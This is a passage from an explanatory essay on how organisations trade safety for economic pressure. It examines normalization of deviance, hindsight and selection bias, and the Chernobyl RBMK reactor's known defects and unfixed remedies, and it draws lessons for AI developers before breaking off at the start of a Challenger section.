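# When safety gave way to economic pressure: Chernobyl, climate policy, scientists' self-regulation, and what they imply for advanced AI

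## How can we tell that safety was sacrificed to economic pressure?

Safety measures take time and money, so organisations sometimes refuse or delay them. Sociologists, lawyers and engineers have studied this problem mainly through disasters, including the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear power station explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger the same year, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Climate change also raises the question of whether safety is being sacrificed to economic pressure, but over decades, and researchers now ask it about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

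*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with earlier technological disasters and argues that people knew of the hazards behind such disasters beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept them from acting. Proving this requires evidence of what people knew and why they decided as they did, beyond the fact that someone gave a warning and a disaster followed.

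### Four terms

Production pressure is the push to meet output, schedule or cost targets, which works against measures that slow or stop work. A delivery driver with more parcels than his shift allows feels it each time he decides whether to fasten his seat belt for a two-minute drive, even though nobody has told him to leave it off. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pressure also shifts the burden of proof inside organisations. Staff who once had to show that it was safe to continue now have to show that it is dangerous before anyone will stop.

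An external cost is harm that falls on people other than those who decide and profit. A bar that plays loud music until two in the morning earns money from its customers, while its neighbours lose sleep. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories of hazards such as asbestos, notes that the cost of prevention is usually tangible and often immediate, and that it is clear who pays. The cost of doing nothing tends to come later and to fall on people nobody can yet identify. A manager defending a budget will therefore notice the cost of prevention more easily than the cost of doing nothing.

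Self-regulation is when a profession or industry sets and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. Friends who call their own fouls in a park football match are regulating themselves, and this works as long as they care more about a fair game than about winning.

An independent regulator is a body that can inspect and stop an activity and does not depend on those who gain from it, such as a food inspector, paid by the council, who can close a restaurant kitchen. Independence does not guarantee that a regulator learns anything useful. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes outside safety reviewers who were fully independent but visited rarely and heard of a problem only if the organisation's own engineers had already classed it as serious.

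### Pressure on a firm and pressure on a state

Firms face commercial pressure from competitors, customers and investors, while states face national economic pressure from production plans, the need for energy or exports, and rivalry with other states. Neither kind of pressure depends on profit. Vaughan points out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that all organisations compete for scarce resources. Universities break recruiting rules to win at sport, police departments break the law to make arrests that bring funding, and governments break it to secure power at home and abroad.

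Firms and governments differ in who can check their decisions. A firm's directors usually answer to a court or an outside regulator that can demand the files, but a government may own the plant, employ the inspector and classify the report, leaving no independent regulator. Their reasons for accepting risk also differ. A firm that refuses a safety measure to beat a rival to market is mostly protecting its own income, while a government that keeps a power station of doubtful safety running may be trying to keep homes heated through the winter, and a blackout harms the public too. Barkett and colleagues concede that their paper treats corporate and state AI development together, although the incentives differ substantially.

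### Two explanations of neglect

Most people explain a disaster as amoral calculation, in which decision-makers knowingly weigh harm to others against gain and choose the gain. Vaughan borrows the phrase "amoral calculators" from a 1984 study by Kagan and Scholz. On this account, a manager estimates what the organisation would gain by breaking a rule, the penalty, and the chance of delaying or escaping it. He breaks the rule if the gain is larger than the expected penalty.

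Some well-known cases appear to fit. Vaughan cites a 1967 study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, in which executives said they had known their conduct was illegal and harmful. She also cites documents in which, on her account, Ford compared the cost of redesigning its Pinto car with a figure for the lives that accidents would take without the redesign.

But researchers have assumed amoral calculation far more often than they have tested it. Vaughan reports that Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies in 1989 and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2. The sample is small, and officials who did weigh the costs may have left no trace of it, so the count does not refute amoral calculation, though it does make it a poor default explanation. Managers also break rules through incompetence, misunderstanding of the law or inattention, and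 in a large organisation, employees' individually legitimate acts can add up to a violation that none of them can see.

In her study of the Challenger launch, Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a known departure from a safety standard comes to seem acceptable because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a driver sees a warning light on the dashboard, and a mechanic tells him it can wait. A month later the light comes on more often. The driver now compares it with last month, when the car ran well, instead of with the handbook's instruction to stop.

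In an organisation, the process runs through official channels. Staff notice an anomaly, analyse it as a possible danger, conclude that it is within tolerable limits, and carry on. When nothing goes wrong, their decision becomes a precedent for accepting a slightly larger anomaly. Each approval is reasonable given the one before it, but after some years the organisation is running a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Vaughan had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but changed her mind while working in the archive.

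Both explanations include economic pressure, but they differ on whether the people in charge saw themselves as trading safety for money. Vaughan argues that production pressure played a critical part in the decision she studied, but that it influenced people before any conscious choice, by shaping how much risk engineers and managers regarded as normal. Economic pressure can therefore lead people to sacrifice safety without intending to.

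The answer also affects the remedy. A heavier fine may deter a manager who weighs the penalty against the gain, but it will do little to change how a team behaves if its members believe they are following the rules.

### What the documents can settle

An organization that sacrifices safety by calculation tends to leave memos that weigh cost against expected harm, findings that staff kept from a regulator, or private statements that contradict public ones. An organization that normalizes risk leaves a long series of small approvals, openly circulated, backed by tests, and signed by people who had no evident reason to lie. Vaughan used rule-breaking as her test of misconduct, and found that what official investigators had taken for violations were signed waivers that the rules allowed.

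Engineers routinely weigh cost against harm, so a memo that does this is not damning by itself. American negligence law rests on the same kind of trade-off. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that a court may find a defendant careless if the precaution would have cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability. The memo becomes evidence of amoral calculation if the people who wrote it left out the harm to outsiders, went ahead knowing that the harm was unlawful, or hid the calculation from those who would bear the loss. A tidy file of approvals also proves less than it seems to, because people who expect a lawsuit are careful about what they write. One organisation can contain both good-faith drift among its engineers and amoral calculation by an executive above them who has seen the figures.

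Organisations that have not yet failed are harder to judge, because no commission has opened their archives. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for AI companies, based on how they revise the safety policies they publish. If the revisions follow new findings about safety, the company is probably learning, but if it loosens its policies whenever a competitor moves, normalization is more likely.

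### Five questions for any case

1. Who knew of the hazard, and when? "The company knew" may mean only that a report lay in one office while people in another took the decision.
2. What remedy was available, and at what cost? The cost includes delay and lost output. If there was no workable remedy, nobody sacrificed anything by failing to apply it.
3. Who objected? An objection with a date on it from before the failure is worth much more than a recollection from after it. It also matters whether the objector had approved the same practice earlier.
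4. Who decided, and for what recorded reason? The recorded reason may not be the real one, but it is the best place to start, and a missing record is worth noting.
5. What changed after the failure? If the organisation fitted the remedy within months and for a modest sum, technical difficulty was probably not the obstacle. This evidence needs care, because a disaster also brings new knowledge and new money.

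The evidence that safety was sacrificed to economic pressure is strong when the decision-makers knew of the hazard, had a workable remedy, and rejected it on grounds of cost, schedule or national need. If any of these is missing, ignorance, incompetence or honest technical disagreement may explain the decision better.

The European Environment Agency took a similar approach in its 2001 collection. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency gave its authors four set questions and asked them to judge each case by the "spirit of the times" rather than by hindsight, which is hard to do.

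### Hindsight

According to the definition in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight bias arises when people do not realise how much knowing an outcome has changed their view of what came before it, so the event looks more likely than it did in advance. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this research with *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others were also told which of four possible outcomes had occurred, and most of them were told a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

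In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed that it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought had mattered. Those who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Something similar happens to an engineer's warning, which may have been one memo among hundreds before the machine failed but draws most of the attention afterwards.

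FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a moderate effect, while two lower-profile attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. But Kamin and Rachlinski list other demonstrations of the bias, among surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters, and their own study examines a problem close to that of judging a disaster.

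In one study, 76 Stanford University students considered whether a city should pay a bridge operator through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Some heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and others heard it as jurors, after one. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of those judging in advance wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of those who knew of the flood said the city should have done so. In one version, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have turned out, but this made no significant difference.

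*Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that a result can sometimes be proper evidence about the quality of the decision behind it. If a firm puts the chance of failure at one in 100,000 and then fails on its twentieth attempt, its estimate was almost certainly wrong. But the failure doesn't show whether the estimate was honest. The best protection against misjudging that is to rely on documents written before the failure, and to read the reassuring ones along with the alarming ones.

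### The cases that nobody studies

Selection bias is the error of drawing a general conclusion from cases that are unrepresentative because of how they were chosen. It arises here because investigators rarely open the files unless there has been a disaster.

Suppose managers overrule a safety warning in 200 of 1,000 engineering projects. Four of those 200 fail, and the other 996 projects finish without an accident. An investigator who studies only the four failures will find an overruled warning in every one and may conclude that overruling a warning leads to disaster, even though no harm followed in 196 of the 200 cases, or 98%. Some of those 196 warnings were mistaken, while others were about real dangers that the project was lucky to escape, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

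To learn whether the warnings predicted failure, the investigator also needs to look at the 800 projects in which nobody overruled a warning. In this example none of them failed, so projects with an overruled warning did have a higher failure rate, 2% against zero. If 16 of the 800 had failed, the rate would have been 2% in both groups and the warnings would have been useless as a guide, but the four files that prompted the inquiry would have been the same.

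None of this excuses the 200 managers. A 2% risk that would be trivial for a missed deadline is appalling when passengers could die. The figure also helps explain normalization. A team that takes a 2% risk each time has about an even chance of getting through 34 attempts without an accident, and after 34 successes most people would call the practice safe.

Published collections of cases have this bias. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, acknowledge that most cases in the two volumes are "false negatives", in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The agency's reviewers also looked for the opposite error, examining 88 supposed false alarms and accepting only four as clear cases, according to PreventionWeb. Irish Environment lists the four as swine flu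 in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight.

A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects that the definition largely determined the result, since a case counted as a false alarm only if a government had already regulated and scientists had high confidence that the risk was low. The objection has merit, and four is better read as a minimum than as a rate. The 88 cases were also ones that somebody had complained about, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all warnings prove false.

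Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their evidence. They chose their disasters because the records were so full, and they say the cases establish how organisations drift, "not how often they end in failure". Estimating how often would require records of warnings that were not followed by an accident and of hazards that people removed in time. Those records are sparse, because a prevented accident seldom leads to an inquiry.

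## What was known about the Chernobyl reactor's defects, and why were they not fixed?

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, the reactor in Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. In 1990 the Soviet nuclear regulator appointed a commission to investigate the accident under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer of the station. Its members read the design papers, letters between institutes and the operating logs. An English translation of their report is an annex to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG, a group of experts that advises the head of the IAEA on nuclear safety, wrote the main text, and specialists call the whole volume INSAG-7.

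These papers show that Soviet engineers had found both defects that destroyed the reactor and proposed remedies for both years before the explosion. It is harder to establish why nobody applied the remedies.

### How the reactor worked

The RBMK-1000 was a Soviet reactor design that turned 3,200 megawatts of heat into about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Like other reactors, it ran on a chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The power stays steady if each split causes, on average, exactly one more. The released neutrons are at first too fast to split other nuclei efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down.

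The RBMK's moderator was a graphite stack 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across. About 1,660 vertical metal tubes ran through the stack. They held the uranium fuel, and pumps drove water up through them to carry off the heat. The water began to boil on its way up, and the steam went to the turbines.

Water also slows neutrons, as graphite does, and absorbs some of them. Most Western power reactors rely on water alone to slow the neutrons, so if it boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction dies down. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing the neutrons even without water in the tubes, so boiling mainly reduces the amount of water left to absorb them. More neutrons survive, the power rises, and the extra heat makes more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids", and a reactor in which more steam means more power has a positive void coefficient.

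The strength of the effect depended on what else in the core was absorbing neutrons. A new RBMK had about 240 extra absorbers among its fuel, and with these in place, more steam lowered the power. As the fuel burned up, operators took the absorbers out, and more steam began to raise the power instead. By April 1986, only one extra absorber remained in Unit 4.

### How much steam would it take?

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from steady. At zero the power is constant, and above zero it rises. Almost all neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but well under 1% appear seconds later, as the fragments decay. How fast the power rises depends on this delayed fraction, written β. While reactivity is below β, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for machinery to respond. Once reactivity reaches β, the chain reaction can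 grow on the instantaneous neutrons alone. This is called prompt criticality, and the power can then multiply many times within a second, much faster than any control rod moves.

According to INSAG-7, studies made after the accident put the effect of losing all the water at between +4β and +5β for a core in its normal refuelling cycle. Take the midpoint, 4.5β, and assume that reactivity rises in proportion to the share of the water that turns to steam. Prompt criticality then comes at the share *f* for which

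*f* × 4.5β = β, so *f* = 1 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.22.

Turning about 22% of the water into steam would be enough. The figure is 25% at +4β and 20% at +5β. The calculation also assumes that the reactor starts out steady and that nothing counteracts the added reactivity. In reality the relationship is not linear, and fuel absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, which removes some reactivity. The 22% is therefore a rough indication of scale rather than a threshold.

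The designers had expected the reactor to shut itself down after a large leak, because they calculated that reactivity would climb to about +2β as the tubes emptied and then fall below zero. Later calculations, the first in 1980, gave +5β.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test programme for Unit 4, went to prison after the accident. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he pointed out that even the designers' own curve was unsafe because it passed through +2β. He had strong reason to blame the designers, but +2β is twice the reactivity needed for prompt criticality.

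### A shutdown that first raised the power

Operators controlled the reactor's power with 211 rods that absorbed neutrons, pulling them out to raise it and pushing them in to lower it. In an emergency, the operator pressed a button that moved the rods in together, which engineers call a scram.

Each control rod ran in its own water-filled channel. When a rod was withdrawn, water took its place and absorbed neutrons, which partly offset the effect of removing the rod. The designers therefore attached a length of graphite, called a displacer, below most of the rods to keep the water out. The displacer was shorter than the core, so when the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

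When the rod came down from that position, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose at the bottom of the core while the absorbing part of the rod was only just entering at the top. Specialists call this the positive scram effect. The rods travelled at 0.4 metres per second and took 18 seconds to go all the way in, so the graphite took about three seconds to clear the water from the bottom.

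If most of the rods were already partly inserted, the effect was harmless. It became dangerous when nearly all of them were fully out, because then almost every rod added to the power at the bottom of the core at the same moment. Engineers tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. The Steinberg commission cited calculations for three margins:

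- With about 30 rods, a scram cut reactivity strongly.
- With about 15, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds.
- With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the last case was like braking, switching off the engine and finding the car accelerating.

### The warnings

The first draft of the RBMK, in 1965, had safer control rods than later versions. Their absorbing sections were 7 metres long, which covered the whole height of the core, and the draft reserved 68 rods for emergencies. The technical design that followed shortened most of the absorbing sections to 6 metres and cut the number of emergency rods to 20. In the final working design, most of the absorbing sections were 5 metres long. The Steinberg commission traced these changes but did not say what prompted them.

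The first RBMK, Unit 1 of the Leningrad station, began running in 1973. As engineers there removed the extra absorbers, they measured the void effect, which rose from −0.22β with 211 absorbers to +5.1β with 32. At about +5β, the distribution of power across the core could become lopsided in three minutes, and the commission called a reactor in this state unstable and hard to control.

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the same unit destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The ministry that had built the reactor seems not to have been satisfied, because in May 1976 it set up a commission to refine the safety requirements for RBMKs. The resolution recorded that the emergency system had to act fast enough to cancel the reactivity that steam would release. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which was in charge of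 the science behind the RBMK, wanted an additional, faster emergency system.

Dyatlov's article in Nuclear Engineering International lists three recommendations from 1976: lower the void coefficient, change the design of the rods and install fast-acting emergency protection. He also claims that the ministry's scientific council decided to limit the void effect to 0.5%. By his figures, the effect at Chernobyl in 1986 was 2.5% to 3%, five or six times the limit.

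The engineers took some steps to address the problem. In 1976 they decided to raise the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8% to 2% and to add an automatic system that evened out the power across the core. Unit 4 at Chernobyl had the richer fuel from the start. But as that fuel burned up, the void effect still came close to +5β, and nobody built the faster emergency system until after 1986.

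No one told the people who ran these reactors what had really happened at Leningrad, either. The Leningrad staff, like the staff at Chernobyl later, had let the margin fall well below 15 rods before their accident. Chernobyl's staff could have learned from that, but according to INSAG-7 they knew neither the nature nor the causes of the Leningrad accident.

Engineers found the defect in the rods in November and December 1983, while starting up two new reactors, Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that after a drop to half power the margin would shrink, and a scram might then add reactivity. The institute thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods to remove the water column, studying how the reactor behaved in accidents, and in the meantime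 limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

The chief design engineer's institute replied in February 1984, telling the other organisations and every RBMK plant that it intended to allow no more than 150 fully withdrawn rods, with the rest at least half a metre inside the core. The chief design engineer also said that the design would change. Neither the limit nor the design change was carried out, and INSAG-7 comments that "Apparently the matter was forgotten". Dyatlov reports that a new rod was ready on paper in December 1984, but none reached a reactor before the explosion.

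The proposed limit would not have helped much anyway. The commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it and still let the margin drop to between 3 and 5 rods, when the operating rules already required at least 15. The chief design engineer evidently knew about the effect, but he probably did not understand how bad it could get, since he proposed this limit.

Soviet regulations of 1974 required designers to list every departure from the safety rules in the plant's safety report and to get the regulator's permission for each. The commission found that the RBMK violated at least nine articles of the rules, and that the safety report for Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 listed no departures. The Challenger files, by contrast, contained signed waivers. Because the report recorded no violations for Unit 4, nobody worked out how to compensate for them, and operators received instructions that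 did not match the reactor.

The directors of the design institutes and their colleagues maintained in their own 1991 report, also printed in INSAG-7, that Unit 4 met the standards of the late 1960s and early 1970s. That is hard to accept, because a resolution of July 1975 required the designers of these units to follow the newer rules.

### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

The test concerned how to keep the cooling pumps running if the station lost its outside electricity supply. The pumps would need another source at once, and the chief design engineer had suggested the turbine generator, which keeps spinning for a while after the steam stops. The Steinberg commission held that tests of this kind should be done before a reactor goes into service, but Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without one. A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the current did not last long enough,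 and engineers tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. Unit 4 therefore supplied electricity for more than two years with one of its safety provisions unproven. The commission gave no reason for this, though a deadline would be an obvious explanation.

Operators began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, before a planned maintenance shutdown. By 07:10 the margin was 13.2 rods. The rules said that below 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately, but they kept it running. The figure was in some doubt because the computer program had left 12 rods out of its calculation, but the commission assumed that the staff broke the rule deliberately.

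At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor kept running at half power until 23:10.

When a reactor's power is lowered, a fission product called xenon-135 builds up in the core. It absorbs neutrons strongly, so operators have to withdraw control rods to keep the chain reaction going. At 00:28, as the Chernobyl operators switched from one control system to another, the power collapsed from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30. They withdrew more rods to raise it, reached 200 megawatts, and decided to go ahead with the test, although the test programme called for 700.

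The margin was now 8 rods, but nobody in the control room knew this. Engineers calculated the figure after the accident, at another power station, from a magnetic tape.

At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine and the test began. Four of the eight pumps gradually slowed, and for the next half-minute the power did not rise. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel overheated and burst the tubes around it. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two broken tubes, but more than two broke. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate on top of the reactor, and this tore the remaining tubes apart.

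The commission could not find out why the operator pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov, who was in the room, insisted that everything was calm and that the staff wanted to shut the reactor down because the work was finished. Steinberg gives the same explanation. INSAG wrote that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, though the rods were probably "a decisive contributory factor". It added that the answer hardly matters, since the reactor had several weaknesses that could have led to much the same accident.

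Demand for electricity plainly changed that night's events only once, when the grid controller requested a delay. INSAG attributed the operators' trouble reaching the planned power partly to the long period at half power. But the controller had to supply a city and had no way of knowing what the delay would do inside the core.

### Who got the blame

In August 1986 Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov presented an official account to a meeting of experts in Vienna, attributing the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules" by the staff. They did not mention that the rods could add reactivity. INSAG found the account plausible, looked for no alternative, and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. The report was published that September. Analysts abroad then had difficulty reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data, looked for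 a missing cause, and identified the positive scram effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

On 1 May 1986, less than a week after the accident, V.P. Volkov, who headed a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, wrote to his director that the reactor's design had caused it, not the actions of the staff. The institute then compared 13 possible scenarios with the recorded data. The data contradicted all of them except the effect of the graphite displacers.

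Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, also heard in June that the designers had made crude errors. He does not know why the account given in Vienna was different, but he guesses that the ministry responsible persuaded the government to protect the reputation of Soviet nuclear power. That may well explain a decision made in the summer of 1986, after the explosion, but it does little to explain why nobody changed the rods in 1984.

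INSAG published its revision in 1992 and withdrew several of its charges against the operators:

- It had written that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat. There was no such rule, although INSAG thought there should have been.
- No document forbade running all eight pumps together, though the flow through some of them exceeded the limits.
- The chief engineer had the authority to let staff disconnect the emergency cooling, and he had done so. INSAG did not think this had affected the accident. The Steinberg commission agreed that it made no difference, but still counted it as a violation of another part of the procedures.
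- Operators had blocked a device that would have shut the reactor down when both turbines stopped. At low power the procedures required them to block it. INSAG-1 had claimed that this device would have saved the reactor, but since it would have triggered the same faulty rods, INSAG now thought that it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner.

INSAG still faulted the operators. They had let the reactivity margin fall below the limit and withdrawn nearly all the control rods so far that an emergency shutdown could not have worked quickly even if the rods had been sound. They had also left the emergency cooling disconnected for 11 hours, which INSAG saw as a sign that they took such safety systems lightly. It most strongly criticized their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power, and thought they should have stopped instead.

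Dyatlov rejected most of this in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that he had chosen 200 megawatts because it was enough for the test, not because he could get no more. He accepted that the operators had overlooked the fall in the margin from 15 rods to 8, but he calculated that it added only 0.14 percentage points to a void effect of 2.5% to 3%. That seems fair about the void effect, but the margin also determined what a scram would do. By the commission's figures, a scram at 15 rods would have reduced reactivity slightly, while a scram at 7 increased it.

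The operators may not have been able to know this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. The operating procedures treated the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread and did not mention that the emergency system depended on it. The designers knew about this dependence by 1984, and the commission criticised them mainly for not explaining it to the people running the reactors.

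INSAG also coined the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1 and devoted a separate report to it in 1991. It means that everyone whose work affects a plant's safety takes personal responsibility for it and puts it first, and that managers set the example. In 1986 INSAG directed this criticism mainly at the operators, but in 1992 it extended it to the whole Soviet nuclear industry, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. The term is a useful description but explains little. Saying that the designers neglected the rods because they lacked a safety culture comes close to repeating that they neglected them, without explaining why.

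### What engineers changed afterwards

Soviet officials announced the main modifications less than six weeks after the explosion. The first changes needed little new equipment. Engineers reset the stops so that the rods always stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which removed the water column below the graphite. They also put 30 extra absorbers into each reactor and later raised the number to at least 80. They then installed new rods with longer absorbing sections, and in 1987 and 1988 they tested the fast emergency system that the Kurchatov Institute had asked for in 1976.

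| | April 1986 | After the modifications |
|---|---|---|
| Extra absorbers in the core | 1 (Unit 4) | 80 to 90 |
| Reactivity from losing all the water | about +5β | about +1β |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4%, in stages |
| Normal operating margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods |
| Margin that requires a shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Time to insert the ordinary rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
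| Fast emergency system | none | 24 rods in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

INSAG did not check these figures and attributed most of them to Soviet officials. Neither INSAG nor the Soviet commissions gave a cost for any of the work. Part of the cost was permanent, because the extra absorbers sit in tubes that would otherwise hold fuel, and richer fuel costs more to make.

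### Was it economics?

Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that when economics and safety conflicted, economics "always came out on top". He argues that the Soviet Union badly needed money. Geologists had found enormous oil and gas deposits in Siberia, and nuclear power stations would free that fuel for export. The alternative to the RBMK was the VVER, which holds its fuel and water in a single large steel pressure vessel. Soviet industry could not mass-produce these vessels, but it could easily make the parts of an RBMK.

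His commission had published documents that support part of this. In 1966 the government approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from RBMKs. Planners compared an RBMK, a gas-cooled reactor and a VVER for Chernobyl. They judged the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds, but found that its development was further along and its equipment more readily available. The two ministries concerned chose the gas-cooled reactor in September 1968, then switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. The commission's report does not mention oil and gas exports as a reason, so we have only Steinberg's opinion for that part of the argument.

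The historian Sonja Schmid calls the RBMK a puzzling choice in *Producing Power* (2015), her history of the Soviet nuclear industry. Soviet planners passed over two designs that looked like better value, so cost alone does not explain the decision. It is easier to understand if the economic pressure was to add generating capacity quickly, using factories the country already had.

Steinberg's points about exports and pressure vessels mainly concern why the Soviet Union built the RBMK, not why it left the reactor's defects unfixed. The evidence that it left them unfixed for economic reasons is strong for the void coefficient and much weaker for the control rods.

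The commission traced the high void coefficient to the designers' wish for "large fuel burnups (i.e. high economic efficiency)", which means getting as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. Lowering the coefficient meant giving up some of that efficiency for as long as the reactor ran, so the designers had to trade off safety against output, and they favoured output.

The rods are harder to see in the same way. One remedy was to reset the stops, which engineers did within weeks once they had a reason to. Rods left in the core absorb neutrons, so this must have reduced fuel economy somewhat, and fitting new rods would have required taking reactors out of service. But none of the papers the commission cites records anyone rejecting either measure because of its cost. INSAG's explanation is that most of those involved believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

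Before the accident, the designers did give economic reasons for weakening other protections. In their documentation for the control system, they wrote that the traditional approach of shutting a reactor down rapidly and completely at every emergency signal was unacceptable, because RBMK stations supplied a large share of the electricity on their grids. They preferred to reduce power gradually in every emergency except a total loss of electricity. In 1983 they ruled out an automatic switch in the protection against low water levels because it would have led to complete shutdowns, and left operators to do the switching by hand. The commission concluded that when designers had to choose between meeting a safety requirement and keeping a unit running, they would keep it running and rely on the operator to compensate for the unmet requirement.

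These papers are the best evidence for the economic explanation because they were written before the accident. They do not prove that the designers were callous, since a designer could reasonably worry about blackouts.

The commission also reported that bonuses and penalties at most Soviet nuclear stations encouraged staff to put planned output first. It said that a long-standing habit of meeting the set goal at all costs influenced the operators on the night of the accident, but it cited no evidence of what any particular operator was thinking.

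One explanation that does not depend on money is that the designers got the physics wrong. Soviet computers were outdated, and three-dimensional models good enough to calculate an RBMK's behaviour became available only shortly before the accident. This explains the original mistake about the void effect, but it hardly explains the failure to fix it from 1976 on, because by then measurements at Leningrad had contradicted the design. Dyatlov says that V. Ivanov, a Kurchatov scientist, calculated the true curve several years before the accident, but that the administration did not believe him and ran no calculation or experiment to check.

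Complacency is another reason the defects were not fixed. Representatives of the Kurchatov Institute later admitted that many accident-free years with military reactors had firmly convinced them that correct instructions were enough to keep a reactor safe. Dyatlov recalls that operators had sometimes seen alarms for excessive power just after a scram, and had dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. He later came to think that the surges were real. Dismissing the alarms closely resembles what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

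Secrecy kept knowledge of the defects from those who needed it most. The reactor came from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also developed nuclear weapons and had its own closed cities. Steinberg, who admires the ministry's achievements, describes it as having "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition". Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry. Several institutes shared the design work, a different ministry ran the stations, and the commission could find nobody responsible for overall safety.

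By the standard set out earlier, the case is strong on two of three counts. The designers knew of both defects, and workable remedies existed, but the record of why those remedies were not applied is patchy. The commission did not report any document in which someone weighed the risk to the public against output and chose output, so amoral calculation remains unproven. The commission believed that the designers had never worked out how large the consequences could be and did not understand that the result could be a disaster. Yet a page earlier it had written that they were well aware of the possible dangers. Both statements can be true if the designers knew what might go wrong but not how badly.

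Innocent drift explains only part of what happened. The designers left the violations out of the safety report and let operators keep believing that the emergency system would work under any conditions. Steinberg and Dyatlov both came from the operating side and had reason to stress this, but the design institutes' own report agreed with the commission on the main causes of the accident.

INSAG wrote of "the inevitable pressures to meet production goals" and attributed the failure to the lack of a regulator strong enough to resist them. An independent regulator could have asked in 1984 whether anyone had changed the rods, whatever the reason for the delay. The Soviet Union had no such regulator, and in 1991 the commission found that the country's nuclear regulators still had no legal basis and too little money and staff to do the job.

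## How were engineers overruled at NASA's contractor and at Boeing?

The Chernobyl papers record what engineers knew but very little about why managers did nothing. The argument over launching the space shuttle Challenger is better documented. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers spent more than two hours discussing whether it was too cold to launch. Many of them later testified about the discussion, and the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) includes long extracts from their testimony.

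Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

### A joint that opened under pressure

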